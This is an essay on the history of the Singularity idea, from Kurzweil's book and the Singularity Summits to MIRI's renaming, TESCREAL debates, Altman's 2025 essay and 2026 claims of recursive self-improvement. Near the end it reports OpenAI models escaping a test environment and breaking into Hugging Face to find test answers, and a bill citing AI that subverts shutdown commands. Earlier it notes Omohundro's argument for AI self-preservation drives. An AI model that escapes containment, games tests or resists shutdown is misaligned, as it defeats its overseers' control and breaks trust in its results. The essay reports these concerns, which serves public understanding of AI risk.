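Viking published Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in September 2005, and the book did more than any other to bring the Singularity to a general audience. Kurzweil was good at publicity. He already ran a website with more than 600 articles and a daily newsletter, and he set up another for the book at singularity.com. Eight months later he was the main speaker at a conference on the subject. The organisers called the book a bestseller in their press release. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the release to the Extropians' list and warned that seats were going fast. Kurzweil predicted in the release that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and that by the 2040s civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent".

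### The Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky's charity, the Singularity Institute, founded the series with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran a hedge fund. Thiel was the kind of donor Yudkowsky had hoped for in his plan of 2000, and by 2009 he had given the Institute more than $100,000. A Stanford programme on minds and machines hosted the summit, and sponsors included Thiel's fund, a drug company, a design studio and a student transhumanist club. Entry was free, and Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) listed about 1,800 seats. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, a well-known opponent of re-engineering humans, spoke from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image.

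The organisers gave each speaker a question, and many of the questions were about what people should do. Kurzweil's was partly about how humans would stay in control, Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion to benefit humanity, and Cory Doctorow's was whether technology would serve us or control us. Yudkowsky told the San Francisco Chronicle before the event that the result would be "very, very good" or "very, very bad", depending on whether people got it right.

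The Summits became a yearly event and from 2009 alternated between New York and the San Francisco area. They were never very large. About 600 people came to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco in 2007. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) put attendance in New York at more than 800, with weekend tickets at $498. The blog post *The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)* (2010) reported 600 people at a San Francisco hotel, where the talks ran for ten hours and the room was still almost full at seven in the evening. The Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, gives a regular attendance of over 800 on its page *Singularity Summit*, which seems too high for the Californian years.

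The science writer Ronald Bailey covered the 2007 meeting for the libertarian magazine Reason. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported that Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, doubted that progress in general was accelerating. Norvig said global output had grown by a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century (a figure that fits output per person better than total output), and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. At 1.6 per cent, both output and its yearly increase double about every 44 years, whereas Kurzweil thought the rate of progress doubled every ten.

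Kurzweil replied by video link that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that output figures ignore how much better products become. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, and thirty years later a much more capable iMac cost $1,149. This is a good reply about computers, but it doesn't explain life expectancy, and it reduces a law about all progress to a claim about one group of industries.

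Other speakers discussed what to do about machines that improve themselves. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such machines would behave like ideally rational economic agents, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He thought the drive to acquire resources could make them dangerous competitors, whatever goals their builders had in mind, so he wanted people to teach them human values. James Hughes, who directed an organisation that studied the ethics of new technology, suggested treating dangerous AI like nuclear weapons and letting only governments own it. Bailey objected that governments had killed more people than anyone else, and concluded that everyone should hope the Institute built a friendly AI first.

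Speakers made bold forecasts. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, wrongly predicted that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also got the date wrong in his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", though the title made it depend on effort.

The programmes became more respectable over time. In 2008 the organisers put Kurzweil on stage with two of his critics, John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, a few months after Zorpette's special report in IEEE Spectrum. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke in 2009, and the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman in 2012. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Time put the Singularity on its cover in February 2011. *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), written by a member of the 2008 audience,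 predicted that within a few years a business plan without a section on the Singularity would look incompetent.

The Institute was less confident about dates than its most famous speaker, Kurzweil, who still expected the Singularity in 2045. He was on the programme of the 2012 Summit, where Stuart Armstrong presented a study of AI forecasts that he had written with Kaj Sotala. They found that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, and that experts seemed to do no better than anyone else. The Institute took this as a reason to admit that nobody knew whether AI was near or far. It later added a note that an error in the dataset had caused the paper's findings, so the study, including its result about forecasters' own lifetimes, is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

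### Yudkowsky's three schools

At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky gave a talk on what "Singularity" meant, and he published a short version that month. Yudkowsky (2007) divided writers on the Singularity into three schools, which correspond to the three meanings the word already had in 1983. He also separated a modest "core" claim in each school from a "strong" one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
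| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds greater than human will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Cleverer minds can make minds cleverer still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, until superintelligence exists |

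Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the first AI more intelligent than humans to describe computers in 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out all such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because once machines do the research, progress should run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and outpace the old curve. Kurzweil's charts did extend beyond that point, so he could not use the other two schools to support his later dates.

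The third strong claim compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Years later, in an interview with Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky put it in symbols. Suppose that an improvement of size δ makes a program clever enough to find further improvements worth k times as much, and that these lead to more in the same proportion. If k is less than 1, the total is

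δ(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = δ/(1 − k).

With k = 0.9 the program ends up with ten times the original improvement, and with k = 0.99 a hundred times. Yudkowsky called this a fizzle. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until k falls or the program hits a physical barrier. The formula contains no dates. Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody had a graph of progress towards the point where this begins, so nobody could know whether it was near or far away.

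The essay ends with a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which Yudkowsky attributed to people who have read a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity. They learn none of the three arguments, only that some nerds expect something enormous to happen: "It's geek religion, man." He found this more annoying than people confusing the other three meanings.

### Thiel and the popcorn

Thiel had helped to found the Summits with Kurzweil, but he disliked the attitude of Kurzweil's book. He explained why in a 2015 public conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, who published the transcript as *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*. Cowen asked which number he should check after a long nap to find out whether technological stagnation had ended. Thiel rejected the question because he didn't think stagnation would end or continue automatically, and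 he said it would never end if everyone took a nap. He also criticised *The Singularity Is Near* and its accelerating charts for suggesting that people need only "sit back, eat popcorn" and watch the future as if it were a film.

In a talk on the economy at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel argued for faster innovation. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal sceptical of transhumanism, asked him what would happen when growth reached its limits, and he replied that people would deal with further bumps when they came to them. At a panel the same weekend, which The New Atlantis also covered, Thiel said that once he had learned about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he saw there was a problem, it had never occurred to him not to do so.

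Thiel's complaint fairly describes Kurzweil's advice to stay healthy and stick around, but not Kurzweil's own career or most talks at the Summits. Thiel feared that people would do too little and the future would arrive late, whereas Yudkowsky feared that somebody would build the wrong machine. Like the Extropians, Thiel was pessimistic about government and placed his hopes in private companies. In the same conversation he called AI "slightly overhyped", which was a poor prediction for the next ten years.

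### A university for executives

After reading Kurzweil's book, the physician and space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis decided to start a school based on its ideas. He and Kurzweil began planning it in 2008, and Kurzweil announced Singularity University, which gave no degrees, at the TED conference in February 2009. NASA provided space at its research park in Mountain View, and Google provided money. According to Slashdot's *NASA and Google To Back New "Singularity University"*, the founders planned a nine-week summer course for 120 students at $25,000 each, and three-day and ten-day courses for executives.

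Kurzweil told a reporter that the students would apply fast-growing technologies to "the pressing problems of humanity". His examples were health, poverty and democracy, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. In June 2010 the New York Times ran a long article on the university, "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday". Ismael (2010) replied on the university's blog, in *The New York Times explained*, that the article was accurate but too narrow, because the school's core goal was to use accelerating technologies on global problems.

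Singularity University needed only the first of Yudkowsky's three schools of thought, accelerating change. A manager can learn how quickly sensors or gene sequencing are getting cheaper and plan a product around it without believing that any machine will ever design a better one. Kurzweil had planned products this way since the 1970s. This made the idea much easier to sell, and the university's corporate partners soon included Cisco, General Electric, Nokia and Autodesk. Twenty years earlier, Autodesk had advertised its software in Mondo 2000 as an aid to the imagination.

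### Psychedelic circles and hipsters

The Singularity is still remembered as an idea that belonged to psychedelic circles and, in some later descriptions, to hipsters. Good evidence from the time supports the psychedelic association, but most of it concerns Terence McKenna's version of the idea, not Vinge's or Good's.

Richard Linklater's film *Waking Life* (2001), animated over video of real people, is an early example. A young man wanders through a long dream, listening to people talk. One of them, the chemist Eamonn Healy, lists the stages of evolution at ever shorter intervals, from billions of years for life to a few centuries for modern science. He concludes that the next stage will combine artificial intelligence with molecular biology and produce a new kind of human being within a generation. Healy makes Kurzweil's argument from milestones in about three minutes, without using the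 word "Singularity". Art-house audiences heard it among speeches about free will, existentialism and lucid dreaming, and Linklater doesn't ask them to believe any of it.

Daniel Pinchbeck, a New York journalist, introduced McKenna's date to a new generation in *2012: The Return of Quetzalcoatl* (2006), a memoir about psychedelics, crop circles and the Maya calendar. The following year he helped start Reality Sandwich, a web magazine on similar subjects. He also spoke at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert, where a series of talks took its name from Palenque, the Maya site where McKenna had taught. The book, the magazine and the talks show that educated, fashionable people in New York and California were discussing a transformation of humanity and a date for it. But Pinchbeck mainly hoped for a change in consciousness, which did not require a superhuman machine.

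The word "hipster" has much less support. In the 2000s it usually meant a young city-dweller with carefully chosen clothes and obscure taste in music. Journalists who met the Summit crowd used other words, such as Bailey's "technosavants". Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* described "perhaps 100 digerati" at the party that opened the 2007 Summit, held in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse. Scientific American called the Singularity "a peculiar movement". The connection with cool magazines is partly retrospective, because Vice and Document Journal interviewed R. U. Sirius about Mondo 2000 many years after it closed. Mondo's editors had left the Singularity out of their list of what obsessed their "hip friends".

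Sirius is the best link between the two worlds. He had started a psychedelic newspaper in Berkeley, and in 2008 he became editor of H+ Magazine, which the main transhumanist organisation published. There he presented life extension and AI to transhumanists. When an interviewer asked him to compare them with his old readers, he said that the Mondo crowd had cared more about living intensely, "more hilariously, more erotically" and "more psychedelically".

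The writer Nikki Olson, who was working on a book about the Singularity, took up his remark in her April 2011 essay "How Do Transhumanists Party?". The podcaster Socrates (2011) includes the essay alongside his interview with Sirius in *R.U. Sirius*. Olson thought that transhumanists were so determined to live until the Singularity that they had lost interest in the present, and she compared them to Christians who limit themselves in this life for the sake of the next. She blamed Kurzweil's forecasts, because their graphs and date had made the future something one must not miss. She suggested that "the relative certainty of 2045" had perhaps led to some apathy about whether individuals could shape the future.

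This is unusually direct evidence for the common description of the period, because it comes from a sympathetic insider at the time. But it is only one person's impression, and Olson hedged it. She also added a correction after readers took her to mean that all transhumanists of the early 1990s had preferred parties to health, when the Extropians were already taking nutrients then.

### Two hundred books and one day

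Kevin Whitesides, a scholar of religion who runs an archive of McKenna's work, has made the largest study of writing about 2012. It forms half of the case studies in his 660-page doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *The Terence McKenna Archives…Back in Action*, Whitesides explains that he assembled more than two hundred books that predicted a worldwide transformation in connection with the Maya calendar and 21 December 2012. He studies what he calls tropes, story elements that writers borrow from one another. His methods include tagging the tropes in each text, mapping which ones appear together, and topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts.

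Whitesides found that the date served more as a "discursive attractor", to which people could attach almost any unorthodox belief, than as a single prophecy. The books combined New Age spirituality, alternative archaeology, conspiracy theories, psychedelic ideas about knowledge, disaster survival advice, and transhumanist speculation. The archive holds, for example, a 2009 survival guide by Bob Thiel that cites McKenna's timewave among other expectations for 2012, and took it from another 2012 writer.

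The study is good evidence that transhumanist ideas reached readers of books about the Maya calendar, but it can't show how many of those readers took the ideas seriously. Because Whitesides chose books that predicted a transformation around 2012, it also can't show how many believers in the Singularity cared about the date, though Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky did not.

In January 2012, eleven months before McKenna's date, *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012* (Sirius, 2012) compared his forecast with Kurzweil's and tried to translate it into engineering. McKenna had promised a world where whatever one imagines "simply comes to be". Sirius thought this might roughly describe a combination of mind-controlled devices, Eric Drexler's molecular machines and desktop factories. None of these was ready, so he saw no reason to expect the transformation on time. He thought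 McKenna, a self-confessed "carnival barker", might have let his followers prop him up on a hemp throne at midnight, but was sure he would have been more surprised if the transformation came than disappointed if it didn't.

December 21, 2012, was an ordinary day. NASA had been so confident the world would not end that it released a video called "Why the World Didn't End Yesterday" more than a week early. Tourists gathered at Maya ruins in Mexico and Guatemala. Reporters greatly outnumbered believers at Bugarach, a French village that some believers expected to survive.

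The failure of the 2012 predictions did less damage than one might expect. Anyone who had predicted a change of consciousness could say that it had begun invisibly, and McKenna had included "nothing at all" among his forecasts. Pinchbeck's next large book, *How Soon Is Now?* (2017), was about the ecological crisis. Sirius stayed with the technological version and in 2015 published *Transcendence*, an encyclopedia of transhumanism and the Singularity written with Jay Cornell. People who had followed only Kurzweil had nothing to explain, since his date for the Singularity was 2045.

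### Selling the name

Two weeks before McKenna's date, on 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, singularity.org, and the Institute agreed to find a new name. The university planned to expand the Summit to cover the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, when the Institute was founded to study self-improving artificial intelligence.

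Muehlhauser told supporters that this was the Institute's biggest change since it founded the Summit. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that it had spent twelve years mostly building a movement and could now announce "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It had enough supporters to find good researchers, if it could afford to hire them. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI. The Institute had tried this kind of work in November, when Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues spent a week on one problem and produced what they thought was enough for one to three papers.

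On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) gave several reasons for the new name. The first was its agreement with the university to avoid confusion between the two. In its market research, researchers also said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They advised a very general name, like those of university departments, because an organisation's work can change. The new name was also easy to spell and pronounce. The mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society".

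The Institute gave up the name because the word "Singularity" had become a nuisance for people who wanted to do technical work, not because the Institute had stopped believing in an intelligence explosion or was embarrassed by 2012. In the discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky had founded, one participant reported that almost everyone outside the field, including nearly every journalist, had confused the Institute with the university. Another said that when he mentioned it in the pub, people who knew the word answered, "ah, Kurzweil!" Others thought "Singularity" sounded pseudoscientific or had lost its meaning.

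People had been complaining about the word for years. In his 2004 blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton argued that the term was wrong for anyone who understood the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He asked readers for a replacement. They offered "technological phase change" and "tipping point", Damien Broderick proposed "the Spike", and Yudkowsky jokingly suggested "International Talk Like a Pirate Day".

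Yudkowsky eventually stopped using the word "Singularity". He told Horgan that it had become "a suitcase word", with too many incompatible meanings. He also said it was false to tell people that wonderful times would come by default, because a good outcome would take hard work that the most important people might have no immediate reason to do. In 2013, a LessWrong reader who welcomed the new name said that they now needed only a substitute for "Singularitarian", preferably one that people could repeat correctly.

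## From a fringe idea to company plans and government policy, 2014 to 2026

Yudkowsky's institute gave up the word "Singularity" just as large companies were starting to work towards one. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. DeepMind and OpenAI both wanted to build machines at least as capable as people. In 2000 Yudkowsky had thought a billion dollars should definitely be enough to reach the Singularity. In 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

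### New words for the goal

Nick Bostrom, who had complained in 1998 that "the singularity" could mean at least three things, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He asked how a machine far more capable than people might arise, how it would behave and how it might threaten them. The book became a bestseller, and Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and Peter Thiel endorsed it. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini point out that Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's reasons for expecting such machines soon and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. The surveys suggested human-level machines by the middle of the century, but about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of them already believed in something like the Singularity, in which case the expert opinion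 Bostrom relied on reflected the old forecasts.

Companies preferred the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Ben Goertzel had used it as the title of a 2007 book at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later worked at DeepMind. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and others adopted the term in the 2010s, at first as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence and later as part of their marketing. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

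Some people still described the future as inevitable after the newer term "AGI" came into use, even though it names a product that somebody has to pay for, build and decide is finished, rather than an event like the Singularity. Fisher and Severini quote Altman calling the coming future "unstoppable" in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". They find the same belief in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, another founder of DeepMind, who avoided the word "Singularity" but wrote as if technology followed a logic of its own.

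Kurzweil kept both his vocabulary and his dates. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gave 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. In 2005 most researchers had thought 2029 far too early, but by 2024 several heads of AI companies expected human-level machines even sooner.

He also argues for the merger of people and machines without relying on a curve. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". The philosopher Susan Schneider replies in the same article that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you. Vinge had raised the same worry in 1995.

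### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman revived the word "singularity" in the industry on 10 June 2025 with a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. The next day Clark (2025) forwarded its opening to two mailing lists, much as the Extropians once shared essays. Nearly 600,000 people had read it by the following April, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). That is about six times the peak sales of *Mondo 2000*.

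Altman begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He means that several processes now reinforce themselves. Researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he adds that this is not the same as a program rewriting its own code without help. Profits from AI pay for more computers to run it. Robots may soon build other robots. He expects all this to feel manageable, because people quickly get used to wonders.

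The essay combines claims that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007. Altman writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. An exponential curve does look like this from every point, so it has no special point and no horizon to cross. If AI also lets people do a decade's research in a year, as Altman suggests it might, a doubling that used to take a year would take about five weeks, and the curve would no longer be the same exponential. Altman doesn't accept Vinge's prediction horizon either, since he describes life in the 2030s, when he predicts people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

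Most of the verbs in the essay describe things that happen or will happen. Altman discusses choices mainly near the end, where he lists what people need to do.

| Subject | What Altman treats as under way | What he treats as a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Small faults already affect hundreds of millions of users | Solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what people collectively want in the long term |
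| Cost and access | The price of intelligence falls towards the price of electricity | Keeping superintelligence out of the hands of any one person, company or country |
| Work | Whole classes of jobs disappear | New policies, and in time a new social contract |
| Merging with machines | "The merge happens slowly" | Whether a particular person decides to "plug in" |
| Building superintelligence | The takeoff has started | None |

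The last row matters most. Altman leaves open who will benefit from superintelligence and how safe it will be, but he never discusses whether to build it. He doesn't use the word "inevitable", but TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* told readers that he had revealed how AGI "is now inevitable". That is an understandable reading, since he never considers stopping in the essay.

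Altman's choices are also vague. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the plan as solving alignment and then muddling through. He asked how users could have "a lot of freedom" if every AI acted on what humanity collectively wanted, and who would decide what that was. Altman wants the world to start discussing limits on that freedom as soon as possible, but Mowshowitz complained that Altman was avoiding the discussion himself.

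One of Altman's smaller claims was that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive because of AI. Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate on Vinge, asked why their wages had not risen by as much. Pay can lag behind productivity for years, so the wage gap does not refute the claim, but wages are a useful check on what people report about their own work.

Altman made one forecast that readers could test within eighteen months, which was that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find new insights. In July 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Fable 5 model produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades.

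### How people now read the 1990s

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about the future of AI depend more on views of history than on technical knowledge. They say a person who expects AGI to transform society has to believe that intelligence does not require biology, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Experiments on current machines cannot settle all three beliefs. They also point to a forgotten forerunner of Kurzweil, the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed how regularly coal production doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

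Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds by comparing innovations with bottlenecks, the missing pieces that delay everything else. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if innovations grow faster, there is a singularity. This extends Hanson's 1998 example of a self-improving engineer to the whole economy. By 2025, though, economists had some measurements. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. At that rate, the amount of research has to grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress steady. This is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't rule out a singularity, because a workforce of machines could grow much faster than that.

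Fisher and Severini's argument is less convincing where they treat the disagreement as hardly technical, because some of the doubts they reported were technical. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, expected that programs trained on human behaviour would not outperform humans. The mathematics of 2026 is evidence against that expectation. Fisher and Severini also describe Vinge as certain of the Singularity, although in 1998 he ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome.

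Their most important point is that believing AGI is inevitable can make it so. A company that thinks AGI is certain has a strong reason to try to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors "have come to believe it is so". They extend Vinge's argument by saying that the competition depends partly on people accepting it, and that admitting how uncertain the forecasts are would leave governments and companies more room to choose.

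Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google and founded her own institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the AI companies' ideas back to the Extropians. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is about spreading through space and conquering death, effective altruism about doing the most good with one's money and time, and longtermism about the interests of people in the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) argues that these movements motivate the effort to build AGI, and that their values come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres concluded that AGI companies centralise power and harm marginalised groups while talking about safety,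 and that researchers should build testable systems for defined tasks.

The personal connections are well documented. Bostrom and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians' list, DeepMind's founders spoke at Yudkowsky's conference, and Altman praised Bostrom's book. It is harder to show that values were inherited, since an engineer can want to build AGI for money or out of curiosity without having heard of Huxley. Globaia's guide to the paper notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

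James Hughes, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when the acronym was new. They compared the idea to a conspiracy theory and objected that it lumped together philosophies that contradict one another. The history of the Singularity partly supports this objection. Yudkowsky, for instance, planned in 2000 to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, but in September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. The acronym covers both positions, so applying it to someone doesn't show what they want to do about AGI.

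On the *Mondo 2000* website, the musician Aragorn Eloff accepted this genealogy and extended it. He traced the ideology back from Kurzweil and Bostrom through *Wired* and the Extropians to *Mondo 2000*, and then to Timothy Leary's writings of the 1970s. He wrote that Leary's dreams were fine "when you're 16", but not for a billionaire who imposes them on everyone else. He also found the billionaires "far, far more boring". His distinction between having a fantasy and having the power to carry it out is sensible, but his genealogy is too simple. *Extropy* first appeared a year before *Mondo 2000*, whose editors showed little interest in artificial intelligence.

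In 2008 John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit and told the audience that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer on a drug trip and that it was "a bummer". In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that he used to find believers in the Singularity funny but that they now scare him. His reasons are ChatGPT, which surprised him, and the alliance between technology billionaires and President Trump, whose administration had encouraged investment in AI and cut regulation.

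Horgan now takes the believers' power seriously, but he still thinks their predictions are wrong. He stands by his 2008 description of the Singularity as an escapist fantasy, mainly citing the lack of breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since then. This is too harsh about cancer. Drugs that remove restraints on the immune system, first approved in 2011, have kept many patients with advanced melanoma alive for years. Slow progress in medicine is also a better argument against Kurzweil's law than against an intelligence explosion, which only requires progress in making machines.

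### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the Singularity was close or had begun. Musk said so in January. In May Demis Hassabis closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated whether to include the line, and that to him "singularity" means "the era that we're in".

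On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. Musk repeated his claim the next day. On 25 July Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

*AI singularity explained*, by Shivam, collected replies from experts, who mostly disagreed with Altman. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim, because Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity". Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the horizon without noticing, much like the passengers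 in Charles Stross's *Accelerando*.

Part of the quarrel was about definitions, as it had been in 1998. Russell and Yampolskiy meant an intelligence explosion, while Hassabis meant a period of history. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed to Kurzweil the view that progress would become impossible to predict, which is Vinge's idea and one that Kurzweil rejects. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, said that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the models at Hugging Face had only pursued a task people gave them. This was a new requirement, and I. J. Good's argument does not include it, because a machine that designed better machines on its owner's orders would also start the explosion.

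Hanson's old proposal for betting on such questions had also become a business. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% chance of announcing AGI by the end of the year. Because OpenAI's managers control that announcement, the price is only weak evidence of what the machines can do.

Altman spoke in the interview as if he were both awaiting the singularity and steering it. "I've been waiting for this my whole life," he said. The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’* also quotes him as saying that this was a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another", and that he would make sure other companies' terrifying visions did not come about. Yudkowsky had talked in a similar way in 1998, when he was a teenager with no laboratory, but Altman runs one of the largest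 AI laboratories.

In November *Fortune* titled a package of articles for its December issue "Welcome to the Singularity". Von Neumann had asked in the same magazine in 1955 whether people could survive technology.

### Machines that help to build machines

In the 1990s, people could argue about AI self-improvement only by analogy with students, chips and brains, but by 2026 they had data. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete at least half the time, based on how many hours they take an expert. Shivam reports that this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours by early 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main software. In one experiment on a safety problem, a group of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a poor result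 and the best possible one, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic found that its models were still much weaker at choosing goals. Although it is one of the companies closest to achieving recursive self-improvement, it stated that this "is not inevitable".

Google DeepMind was more confident. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Hassabis as its head in August, told the Financial Times in November that AI was increasingly helping to develop its own successors, and that this was behind the recent leap in the company's Gemini models. He said Google would keep people in charge of the process because of the danger of losing control. Xataka noted in *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* that he gave no details of how the process worked and named other causes, including the company's own chips and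 research bets made six or seven months earlier.

Citing Google's safety report on one of these models, Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's code, but that in September 2026 about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If those changes took as long as ever and the other 12% took no time at all, the whole job would go only about 14% faster (1/0.88). The real gain is probably larger, since a programmer who directs an AI can finish sooner than one who types everything. But as long as people take part in most changes, their speed limits how fast the machines can improve. Max More had predicted in 1998 that superfast minds would have to work at the pace of the people and institutions around them.

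None of these figures shows whether Yudkowsky's chain reaction will sustain itself. The process has clearly started, but it could still fizzle.

### A bill to stop it

In 2000 Bill Joy asked people to give up the most dangerous technologies, and most of the panel at Stanford told him it was impossible. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

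The sponsors based their case partly on the industry's own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology got ahead of their safeguards. The bill would turn such promises into law.

The ban's definitions are a serious difficulty. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems already have the traits they want to ban. The announcement does say the ban covers systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", and it cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the ban. The summary is narrower, because it tells the agency to have such abilities removed. But it defines superintelligence as a system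 that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and most writers would call a system that only matches human performance AGI.

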